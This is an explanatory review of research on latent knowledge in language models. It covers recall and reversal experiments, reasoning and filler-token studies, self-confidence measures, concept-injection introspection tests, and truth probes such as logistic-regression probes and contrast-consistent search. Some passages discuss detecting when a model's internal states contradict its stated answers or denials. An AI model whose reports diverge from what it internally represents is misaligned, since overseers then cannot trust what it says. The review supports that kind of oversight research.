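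Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. One of their main conclusions is that models store rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. That may well be right, but a test that requires one success out of two will shrink such differences, and a test that requires four out of four will widen them. The comparisons of direct with reverse questions, and of answers with and without thinking, are safer because the same rule applies to both sides.

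Rewording mattered less than might be expected. Each question had two wordings, one close to the Wikipedia text and one more conversational, with phrases such as "the three guys from Friends Again". Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests for a difference between the two, and none was significant. However, the tests compare overall success rates, so they would not detect a rewording that brought out fifty facts and lost fifty others. Rephrasing may still help an investigator who wants the answer to one particular question.

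### Questions asked in reverse

The direction of a question mattered more. Berglund and colleagues (2024) had found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer the question "What is B?", and called this the reversal curse. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 of their 13 models. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it could answer the direct questions for 82.9% and the reverse questions for 74%.

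To test whether the models did worse on reverse questions because training stores the link in one direction only, the researchers gave them the same questions with four possible answers to choose from. In this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers infer that the models hold the link in both directions and that the difficulty lies in producing the answer.

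The evidence doesn't fully support the first half of that inference. In the multiple-choice version of the question about Bobby Paterson's band, the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question already says that the other founders had left Friends Again, which more or less eliminates one option. More importantly, once "Love and Money" is in the prompt, a model can go from the band to its bassist, in the direction it learned, and match the name. A model with a strictly one-way link could therefore choose correctly. The result does show that a wrong answer to a reverse question often isn't due to a missing fact, and Hart's recognition tests showed much the same about people.

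Thinking narrowed the gap here too, from nine percentage points to two, because it raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and by 12 on direct ones. A model that can write before it answers might list likely bands and check each in the forward direction, in effect writing its own multiple-choice question, though the percentages alone can't show whether GPT-5 does this.

### Reasoning switched on and off

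It is odd that reasoning helps with a question like this, since there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, examines why it does. The study used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, so that the parameters were the same in both conditions. The questions were 1,000 difficult factual ones from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills names into fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

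Their measure is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question *n* times and *c* of the answers are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong. If one answer in 100 is correct, pass@1 is 1%, pass@10 is 10% and pass@100 is 100%. The score for a whole collection is the average over its questions. At *k* = 1 it is ordinary accuracy, and at high *k* it includes answers that the model almost never gives.

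With reasoning on, pass@*k* was higher for all three models on both collections, and the advantage was often larger at high *k* than for single answers. In some cases it nearly doubled, as with Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Reasoning therefore produced correct answers that had hardly appeared in 100 attempts without it, rather than only making fairly likely answers a little more likely. The least capable of the three models gained the most, which the researchers take as a sign that it had more knowledge it couldn't retrieve directly.

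A high pass@100 can also come from guessing. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk in EntityQuestions by keeping only four types of question that have many possible answers: a product's maker, a musician's label, a book's author and a person's spouse. SimpleQA-Verified, however, includes questions that ask for a year, and a hundred varied guesses at a recent year would probably include the right one. If reasoning makes a model's answers more varied, it will raise pass@100 on such questions without improving recall.

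Calderon and colleagues tested this explanation on their own questions. If a model gives the same wrong answer eight times without thinking, more variety could explain why two of eight answers are correct with thinking, but not why seven or eight are. For the models trained to reason, thinking increased both the number of questions they answered correctly at least once and the number they answered correctly nearly every time, so variety can't be the full explanation. The Gemma3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer consistently. Calderon and colleagues suspect that the benefit for recall may depend on training a model to reason, though they note that the models also differ in size and many other ways.

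Multi-step reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gains either. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified require only one fact. The rest are labeled as needing several steps or some reasoning, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more with them. There were few such questions, so the comparison is imprecise.

Pass@*k* is also limited as a way of finding latent knowledge, because someone has to know the right answer to recognize it among a hundred attempts. The encoding test in WikiProfile has the same limitation, since it uses the page on which the fact appears. If nobody knows the answer, a list of a hundred candidates is much less useful, and the important question is whether reasoning makes the model's single answer more accurate.

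### Filler text, related facts and invented facts

To find out how reasoning helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning text with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning, and then had the model answer. With reasoning off, the model's accuracy for single answers was 0.206 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.457 on EntityQuestions. The filler raised these figures to 0.262 and 0.554.

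The filler contains no information about the question, but each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before the answer begins. The model might also work better in reasoning mode because it practiced more in that mode during training. To check this, the researchers inserted "Let me think." only once. The long filler did consistently better than the short one, so the extra computation helps by itself. The rise from 0.206 to 0.262 may still be partly due to the mode, because it compares the long filler with reasoning switched off.

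Performance on SimpleQA-Verified improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler, then declined steadily as the filler grew to 16,000. When the researchers counted many attempts per question, no length of filler did as well as real reasoning. For single answers, the filler produced most of the improvement that reasoning did. With its own reasoning, the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, after the researchers had dropped a few questions from each collection.

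The rest presumably comes from what the model writes. In its reasoning, the model rarely derived an answer. More often it listed possible answers, mentioned related facts or planned web searches it couldn't run. Gekhman and colleagues call the effect of the related facts "factual priming", after the way one idea brings related ideas to mind in people. To test it, they used another model to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed any fact that only repeated the question, and any that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. Then they gave the model the question with the remaining facts and had it answer again. In one version they turned its reasoning off, and in another they replaced its reasoning with the list of facts.

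Both versions did much better than filler of the same length, and the version that replaced the reasoning with the list did best. On EntityQuestions, it matched full reasoning with far fewer tokens. But the first filter left in facts that mentioned the correct answer in another context, which might have been enough to suggest it. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with reasoning off and removed every fact that mentioned the answer at all. The benefit shrank, but the facts still did clearly better than the filler.

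One example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Without reasoning, the model answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. When the researchers gave it that list with the tenth king's entry removed, it again answered Birendra, even without reasoning. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

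The facts a model states in its reasoning may be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 reasoning traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct for 41.4% of the traces that contained only true facts and 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Harder questions lead to more mistakes of both kinds, so the researchers also compared pieces of reasoning about the same question. They plotted the success rate after reasoning with false facts against the rate after reasoning without them, and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the line should have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which is consistent with false facts lowering the success rate. The evidence isn't strong, though, because some of the rates come from as few as ten pieces of reasoning,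 and random error in the rates would also flatten the line.

The direction of causation is also unclear. An invented fact may lead the model to a wrong answer, or both may result from an attempt that was already going badly. To settle this, experimenters would have to insert false facts themselves and see whether accuracy falls, much as the second questioner leads the boy towards a wrong line.

The researchers estimated what a user could gain by keeping only the best reasoning. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified would rise from 27.9% to 30.2% if the model's answers came only from reasoning that contained facts, and to 31.3% if all of those facts were true. The 31.3% figure depends on checking each fact by web search. Someone who can do that could usually look up the answer, so the estimate is more useful to people who train models than to people who question them.

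### Did the model store the answer or infer it?

These experiments all improve a model's answers by adding text before the answer, whether part of a Wikipedia page, a list of facts, the model's own reasoning or filler. The added text may have let the model infer an answer it had never stored. This problem is different for each kind of text.

The Wikipedia text in the encoding test has a median length of 100 words and is a substantial aid. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that nobody could guess from it. They clearly succeeded with the bassist of Love and Money, because the band's city, its founding year and the names of the other members give no hint of "Bobby Paterson". But not all of their facts are names. In one of their less routine examples, they ask what condition caused Erika Nordby to spend two hours without a heartbeat before she was revived. Someone who had never heard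 of her but knew a little medicine might well guess extreme cold. The 95–98% figure for encoding probably includes some guesses like this.

The smallest model, Gemma3-1B, encoded only 14% of the facts from the same texts, so reading the context isn't enough by itself to score well. But a small model is also worse at guessing, so its result doesn't show how many facts GPT-5 could have guessed. A better control would use Wikipedia pages written after a model's training had ended. The model can't have stored anything from those pages, so its score on them would estimate the guessing rate, just as a memory experiment can estimate it by testing people who never heard the list of words.

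The main control for thinking is whether the model had encoded the fact. With thinking, a reasoning model knew 40–65% of the facts it had encoded but didn't know directly, and less than 20% of those it hadn't encoded. If thinking worked mainly by inference from other facts, we might expect it to help with both. Calderon and colleagues admit that this isn't decisive. A model that never stored a fact from some obscure page has probably not stored the neighbouring facts it would need to infer it.

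They prefer recall as the simpler explanation because each of their questions requires only one fact, but a model may still reach the answer by a longer route. In their own example, a model that hasn't stored where Oasis played its first gig may recall that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there for new bands, and combine these facts. The question about the king of Nepal could be another case. A model might have stored who succeeded whom but not each king's number. It could then name the tenth king only after listing the first nine, so the answer would be partly recalled and partly counted.

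The filler experiment comes closest to ruling out outside help. The filler, "Let me think." repeated, contains no clue about any question, so whatever improved the answers was already in the question or the parameters. The experiment can't rule out that the model made an unwritten inference in its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues report that Gemini-2.5-Flash was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington was inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning, and 2018, the correct year, with either real reasoning or the long filler. It may have retrieved the date, or it may have narrowed it down from other things it had stored.

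The distinction matters less for arbitrary facts, such as a bassist's name, than it did for the boy's geometry, because a model can't work out such facts by reasoning alone. The doubtful cases are facts that follow from others or are easy to guess. For these, a correct answer after long reasoning may show only that the model is able to work out or guess the answer.

Several earlier studies, including two from 2025 that Gekhman co-authored, reported knowledge in a model's hidden states that did not appear in its answers. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that some of this knowledge may be facts the model would write out if the prompt were more like its training data. Their results fit this idea, but they couldn't test it because they looked only at what the models wrote.

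## Asking a model what it knows and what it is thinking

The right answer to "Which continent is Kenya located in?" is the same for every model, but the right answer to "How likely are you to answer that correctly?" depends on which model is answering. If models could reliably answer questions about themselves, investigators could find latent knowledge by asking for it. But training text is full of people describing what they know and think, so a model can write a plausible description of itself without access to its own hidden states. Accurate confidence doesn't prove access either, since people's feeling of knowing can come from clues such as how familiar the question is.

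### Two measures from 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced two measures of self-assessment, P(True) and P(IK).

To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". They wanted these probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers rated at 70% are correct. A calibrated model can still have a low AUC. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and rates every answer at 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 because its ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

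Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. Answers that the largest model (52 billion parameters) rated above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. Some of this benefit may come from counting, since an answer that appears in four of five samples is probably more likely to be correct than one that appears once. Anyone who saw the samples could make the same count.

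P(True) is still a judgment about the world, since the model would rate someone else's answer in the same way. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's forecast, before it answers, of whether it will be correct. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were correct as the target. They added an output that turns the last token's hidden state into a probability, and retrained the whole model to match the targets. P(IK) is therefore more like a probe than like anything the model writes.

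Trained only on trivia, P(IK) had an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on supplying the missing word in a story. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

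A model can do well at forecasting whether it will answer a question correctly just by learning which questions are hard for models in general. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability, trained on different text, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average forecast of its own success was 46.3% on the questions only it got right and 40.8% on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 47.7% on the questions only it got right and 40.9% on those only model A got right. The forecasts therefore contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

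### Stated confidence compared with hidden states

Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, finds that recent frontier models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and make decisions based on it. This ability varies between factual and reasoning questions, and between multiple-choice and other formats. The report attributes part of this variation to decision thresholds, with some models tending to act overconfident and others underconfident.

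Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared what models report with what their hidden states reveal. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded the hidden state at the last token, before the model had produced any of its answer, and then checked whether the answer was correct. They averaged the hidden states that came before correct answers and those that came before wrong ones. If *w* is the first average minus the second, and *c* is the point halfway between them, the score for a new question with hidden state *h* is

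score(*h*) = (*h* − *c*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖,

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. A high score means that *h* lies towards the states that preceded correct answers.

The researchers calculated *w* from trivia questions only and tested it on other collections too. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage, and they trained a classifier on the same trivia questions using only a separate model's numerical summary of each question's text. These are the AUCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

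| Questions | Stated confidence | Question text alone | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.580 | 0.759 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.594 | 0.583 | 0.708 |
| Countries of cities | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.880 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.665 | 0.568 | 0.770 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.598 | 0.573 | 0.499 |

Across all six models, the hidden state predicted success better than the model's stated confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved arithmetic or mathematics problems, so the hidden state was the better predictor in every comparison on factual questions. Overconfidence can't explain this result, because lowering all of a model's percentages by the same amount would leave its AUC unchanged. The stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of almost exactly 0.5 on four collections, as it would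 if the model gave nearly every question the same percentage.

As usual, the probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples, here thousands of each model's successes and failures. It did well with as few as 160 examples, so a fairer comparison might show the model a similar number of its own results before asking for its confidence. The models in the study are also much weaker than the best commercial models of 2026, whose stated confidence may be better.

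It is less clear that the hidden states contain self-knowledge. On trivia, the classifier that saw only the question text predicted better than the hidden state for five of the six models, which means that much of the prediction there didn't require the model's internals. On cities, birth years, medals and simple arithmetic, the hidden state predicted better in 23 of 24 comparisons. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the hidden states carry information about the model's own competence.

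Part of that signal could reflect how famous the subject is. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B gave correctly, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, while some of the lowest went to less famous actors and film-makers. A probe that detects how well known a name is would transfer easily from trivia to questions about people and cities, but it would work similarly for any model trained on similar text. Kadavath and colleagues' test, which uses questions that only one of two models can answer, would help to show whether a probe detects fame or what the particular model knows.

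The signal sometimes shows up in the answer. Even when the prompt pressed for an answer, some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, and those questions had especially low scores.

No method predicted success well on the school mathematics problems. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, had more success using a probe to read hidden states after the first four tokens of reasoning, with an AUC of 0.84. But half of his problems were easy and half hard, and one of his two models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. For that model, knowing only which half a problem came from would give an AUC of about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it detected more than the difficulty label. David didn't compare the probe with the models' own reports.

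### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report the fact more accurately than an outsider who has the same text and has studied its behavior. In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) tested for this by having two models predict how the first would behave in hypothetical situations. The second model had been trained on records of the first model's behavior. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

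Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) point out that the ability came from extra training, and that the model may only have simulated its own response, as a person asked what they would order in a restaurant can imagine the menu and choose. Such simulation counts as privileged access, because the second model can't run the first model's computation. But it would help little in finding latent knowledge. If a model's ordinary answer omits something in its hidden states, an accurate simulation of that answer will omit it too.

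The advantage doesn't extend to everything. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) looked for privileged access to knowledge of language and didn't find it. If a model had such access to its knowledge of grammar, its statements about which sentences are acceptable would match its own probabilities for those sentences better than they match a similar model's. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, describe the models that failed as fairly small, so larger ones might do better.

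Experimenters can also ask a model directly about its hidden states. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used a model's hidden states to sort sentences about everyday actions into two groups. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, which the researchers took as a sign of introspection.

Singh and colleagues showed that the model could have done this by reading the sentences. Some of the labels came from a probe trained to detect unethical actions, so they mostly matched the meaning of the text. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels instead, it still measured something in the hidden states, but nothing with an obvious meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. The original success therefore wasn't good evidence that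 the model has access to its hidden states. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that it lacks access, because an arbitrary pattern may be too hard to learn from a few examples.

### Injecting a concept

In most of these tests, nobody controls what is in the hidden state, so it is hard to tell whether the model reported its contents or guessed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solves this problem by inserting a known pattern into the hidden state. He first published the experiments in 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens the method to neurosurgery.

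Concept injection begins with finding a pattern for a word, such as "bread". Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the hidden state just before its reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The result, a list of numbers *v*, roughly represents what is specific to bread.

In a separate conversation, he told the model that he might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he changed the hidden states at one layer from just before the question until the end of the reply:

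*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength. On control trials he changed nothing. A trial counted as a success if the reply was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning the concept. Without that last condition, a model could find itself writing about bread for no reason and conclude that someone must have injected it.

At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two strongest models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials. Because Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best, this figure is probably a slight overestimate. The model had no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Injections that were too weak usually went undetected, and very strong ones produced garbled text or replies dominated by the concept. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was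 "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes. When he injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was obviously no, Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often. He also allowed the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming an injection. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

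Another experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier hidden states to judge its own words. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as though Opus 4.1 had written it, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the bread pattern into the hidden states before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the hidden states.

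### Replications and criticisms

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Qwen named the correct concept in at most 13.9% and Llama in at most 12.9%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The naming rates are the closer comparison to Lindsey's 20%, because he also required the correct concept, though he graded more strictly.

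When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it could read the pattern even roughly, its mistakes should have been related to the injected concept. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On their account, the model gets the name right only because the injection keeps pushing it to write about the concept. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it reported injections about as often as before, but at the later layers it mentioned the concept much less.

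A yes from an injected model isn't very reliable. At many layers, the model was just as likely to say yes when asked whether some other model had received an injection. At the layers where the rates did differ, Qwen still gave some absurd answers. At one setting, it said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so some effect remains.

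A model's denial of an injection could also be misleading, and such denials are a clear case of latent knowledge. When models denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald converted hidden states from the middle layers into probabilities using the model's final table of parameters. The ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials, then fell again in the late layers. Injections during ordinary questions lowered this ratio, so injections didn't favor "yes" in general.

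Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting. If an experiment has only normal and injected trials, every unusual trial is also an injected one, so a model that detects only unusualness will appear to detect injections. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering the hidden states. The four open models they tested often called these trials injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, because outsiders have no access to their hidden states, so those models might still pass.

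*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a counterargument. A pattern for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection, so the pattern's tendency to promote related words can't by itself explain why a model says yes. This is a good reason to think the answer depends on some further computation inside the model, but it doesn't show that the computation represents an injection rather than anything out of place. *Latent Introspection* (2026) makes the task harder by asking about a concept injected into an earlier message. Lederman and Mahowald agree that traces of the concept persist in that experiment, but say it doesn't establish that the model recognizes them.

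### When a self-report counts as access

Suppose a model answers "Asia" to the question about Kenya, then reports that its hidden states also contained "Africa". This counts as access to those states only if the report is true, which can be checked with a probe, and depends on the states themselves. If an experimenter removes "Africa" from the hidden states and the model still reports it, the report was probably a guess based on the question.

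The model's report must also be more accurate than an outsider's guess. Anyone who knows geography could guess that "Africa" was the missing answer, so the Kenya case would be a poor test. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), whose work Singh and colleagues describe, avoided this problem by training models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models later reported the weights accurately, although nobody could have guessed them from the questions. Even so, the models may have stored facts about themselves during training instead of observing their decisions as they made them.

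Lindsey adds that the information must not come from the model's own earlier words, because anyone can read those. He also requires the model to represent that it is in a certain state, in addition to being in it, and acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence of this. Singh and colleagues make a similar demand, using the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state become too large. The rule would be accurate and depend directly on the hidden state, but few people would call it introspection.

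For someone looking for latent knowledge, this last requirement matters less than whether the report's content is correct. An alarm that only signals something unusual can't reveal that the missing answer was "Africa", no matter how the model produces the alarm. Researchers have also trained separate models to describe hidden states in words, but those descriptions need the same checks against guessing.

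## Probes trained to read truth from hidden states

A model's reports about itself go through the same output step as its other answers, and information can be lost there. A probe skips that step and reads the hidden state directly. To train a truth probe, researchers need statements they can already label as true or false. They hope the probe will also work on statements nobody has labelled, and most disputes about truth probes are over whether it does.

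### How to build a truth probe

Researchers begin with short factual sentences, some true ("Paris is the capital of France") and some false ("Penguins can fly"). They run each sentence through the model and save one hidden state, usually the last token's, because only that one can reflect the whole sentence. They often try several layers and keep the one that works best.

The usual method, logistic regression, turns the hidden state *h* into a score and the score into a probability that the statement is true:

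*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ).

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and *b* is a single number added to every score. A score of 2 gives a probability *p* of 0.88. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a loss, which is −ln *p* for a true statement and −ln(1 − *p*) for a false one. When *p* is 0.88, the loss is 0.13 if the statement is true and 2.13 if it is false, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply.

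A hidden state has thousands of numbers and researchers may have only a few hundred statements, so some choice of weights will almost always fit even random labels. Accuracy on the training statements is therefore not evidence that a probe works. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, with 200 questions in each setting and tens of thousands of numbers per question. He used 60% of the questions to fit the weights, 20% to make choices such as which layers to use, and the last 20% only for the final score. Several probes still did far better on the training questions than on the test questions.

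A probe can still learn something peculiar to one subject when only individual questions are held out. A stricter test is to train it on some topics and evaluate it on a different one.

### Early results and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used the stricter test, training a probe on statements about five topics and testing it on a sixth. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which can pick up more complicated patterns than logistic regression. Its inputs were hidden states from five layers of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. This description of the design comes from *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), a later study of the same method. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that a model's internal state can reveal whether a statement is true, both when the model reads the statement and when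 it writes it.

The original probes were trained only on affirmative statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), reports that adding negations to a collection of common facts lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

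A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could succeed by detecting whether the words belong together, as "Paris", "capital" and "France" do, rather than whether the sentence is true. Such a probe would classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, and would get nearly every negated sentence wrong. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in some layers. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were almost perfect on other affirmative facts from layer 4 onward, but their AUC on negated facts was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. An AUC of 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards, so the hidden states did contain useful information. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated facts. Perhaps the model first connects a subject with its property and accounts for "not" some layers later.

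Probes' failure on negated sentences now looks more like a weakness of early probes and smaller models than a permanent obstacle. *Truth is Universal* (2024) improves the probe by separating a general truth direction from one that works only for affirmative sentences, where a direction is the pattern in the hidden states that a probe's weights pick out. The paper reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. The problem may also be shrinking as models improve. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the two directions become more alike in more capable models, so a special probe helps less.

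Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) used simpler statements and simpler probes than Azaria and Mitchell. Each probe's weights were the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements, a method that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues later used for correct and wrong answers. Marks and Tegmark reported that probes built from one collection of statements also worked on others, including negated statements.

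*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes' results with those of a classifier that sees only the words of each statement. This classifier scores about 50% on most of the collections, so wording alone can't explain why a probe succeeds within a collection. In a transfer test, though, the classifier scores 0% when it is trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller. Presumably it learns that true statements tend to begin with large numbers, when true "smaller than" statements tend to begin with small ones.

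On that transfer test, the probe for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 7% and the probe for the 70-billion version scored 55%. The smaller model's probe had apparently learned little more than the wording. The larger model's probe scored far above the wording classifier, so it wasn't following the wording. But 55% is close to chance, and a probe that had learned something irrelevant to numbers would also score about 50%, so the result doesn't show that the larger model's probe tracked truth.

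In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied answers that models wrote themselves rather than statements written by researchers. Probes predicted whether an answer was correct best from the hidden states at the tokens that spell out the answer, such as a name in the middle of a long sentence. Probes trained on one kind of question often did poorly on another.

### When the probe has done the learning

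The hidden states for "Lyon is in France" contain information about Lyon and about France, whether or not the model has connected them. A flexible probe trained on enough sentences about the same places could learn from the researchers' labels which cities are in which countries, and its success would then not depend on the model knowing this.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect when a probe has memorised its task. In a control task, each word gets the same random label wherever it appears, and the same kind of probe is trained to predict these labels. The model can't have learned them, so a probe that succeeds on new sentences containing the same words must have memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity. A probe with low selectivity is poor evidence about the model,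 so one that scores 80% on the real task and 52% on the control task is much better evidence than one that scores 90% and 85%.

As a simpler check, Vera shuffled the labels among the training questions and retrained the probe. Its scores fell to about chance, as expected. This check would catch a mistake that let information leak from the training questions into the test. It can't measure how much a probe memorises, because a probe that memorised the shuffled labels would still score at about chance on new questions. Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topics protect better against memorisation, since a memorised list of city names is little help in judging statements about animals.

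None of these precautions can tell a probe for truth from a probe for what people believe, since both fit labels that people supply.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using any labels. They reasoned that, as a matter of logic, "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question, even when nobody knows which one is. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a formula on the hidden states that satisfies this rule.

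Each question is written once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and the model's hidden state is recorded for both. The most obvious difference between the two states is that one comes from text ending in "Yes" and the other from text ending in "No". Normalisation is meant to remove this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each "No" state.

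A probe of the same form as logistic regression then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". In place of labels, training uses the loss

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²,

averaged over all the questions. The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, confidence, is zero when at least one of them is zero. Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". The consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.10. To get an answer, Burns and colleagues average *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which here gives 0.75, or "Yes".

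| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.75, Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50, undecided |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.50, undecided |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25, No |

Neither consistency nor confidence is enough on its own. A probe could be perfectly consistent while giving 0.5 to everything (second row), or confident while labeling both versions false (third row).

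The last row has the same loss as the first but gives the opposite answer. The method can therefore sort questions into two groups without identifying which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues scored each test set with both possible assignments and took the higher accuracy, though they also describe a possible way to choose between them without labels.

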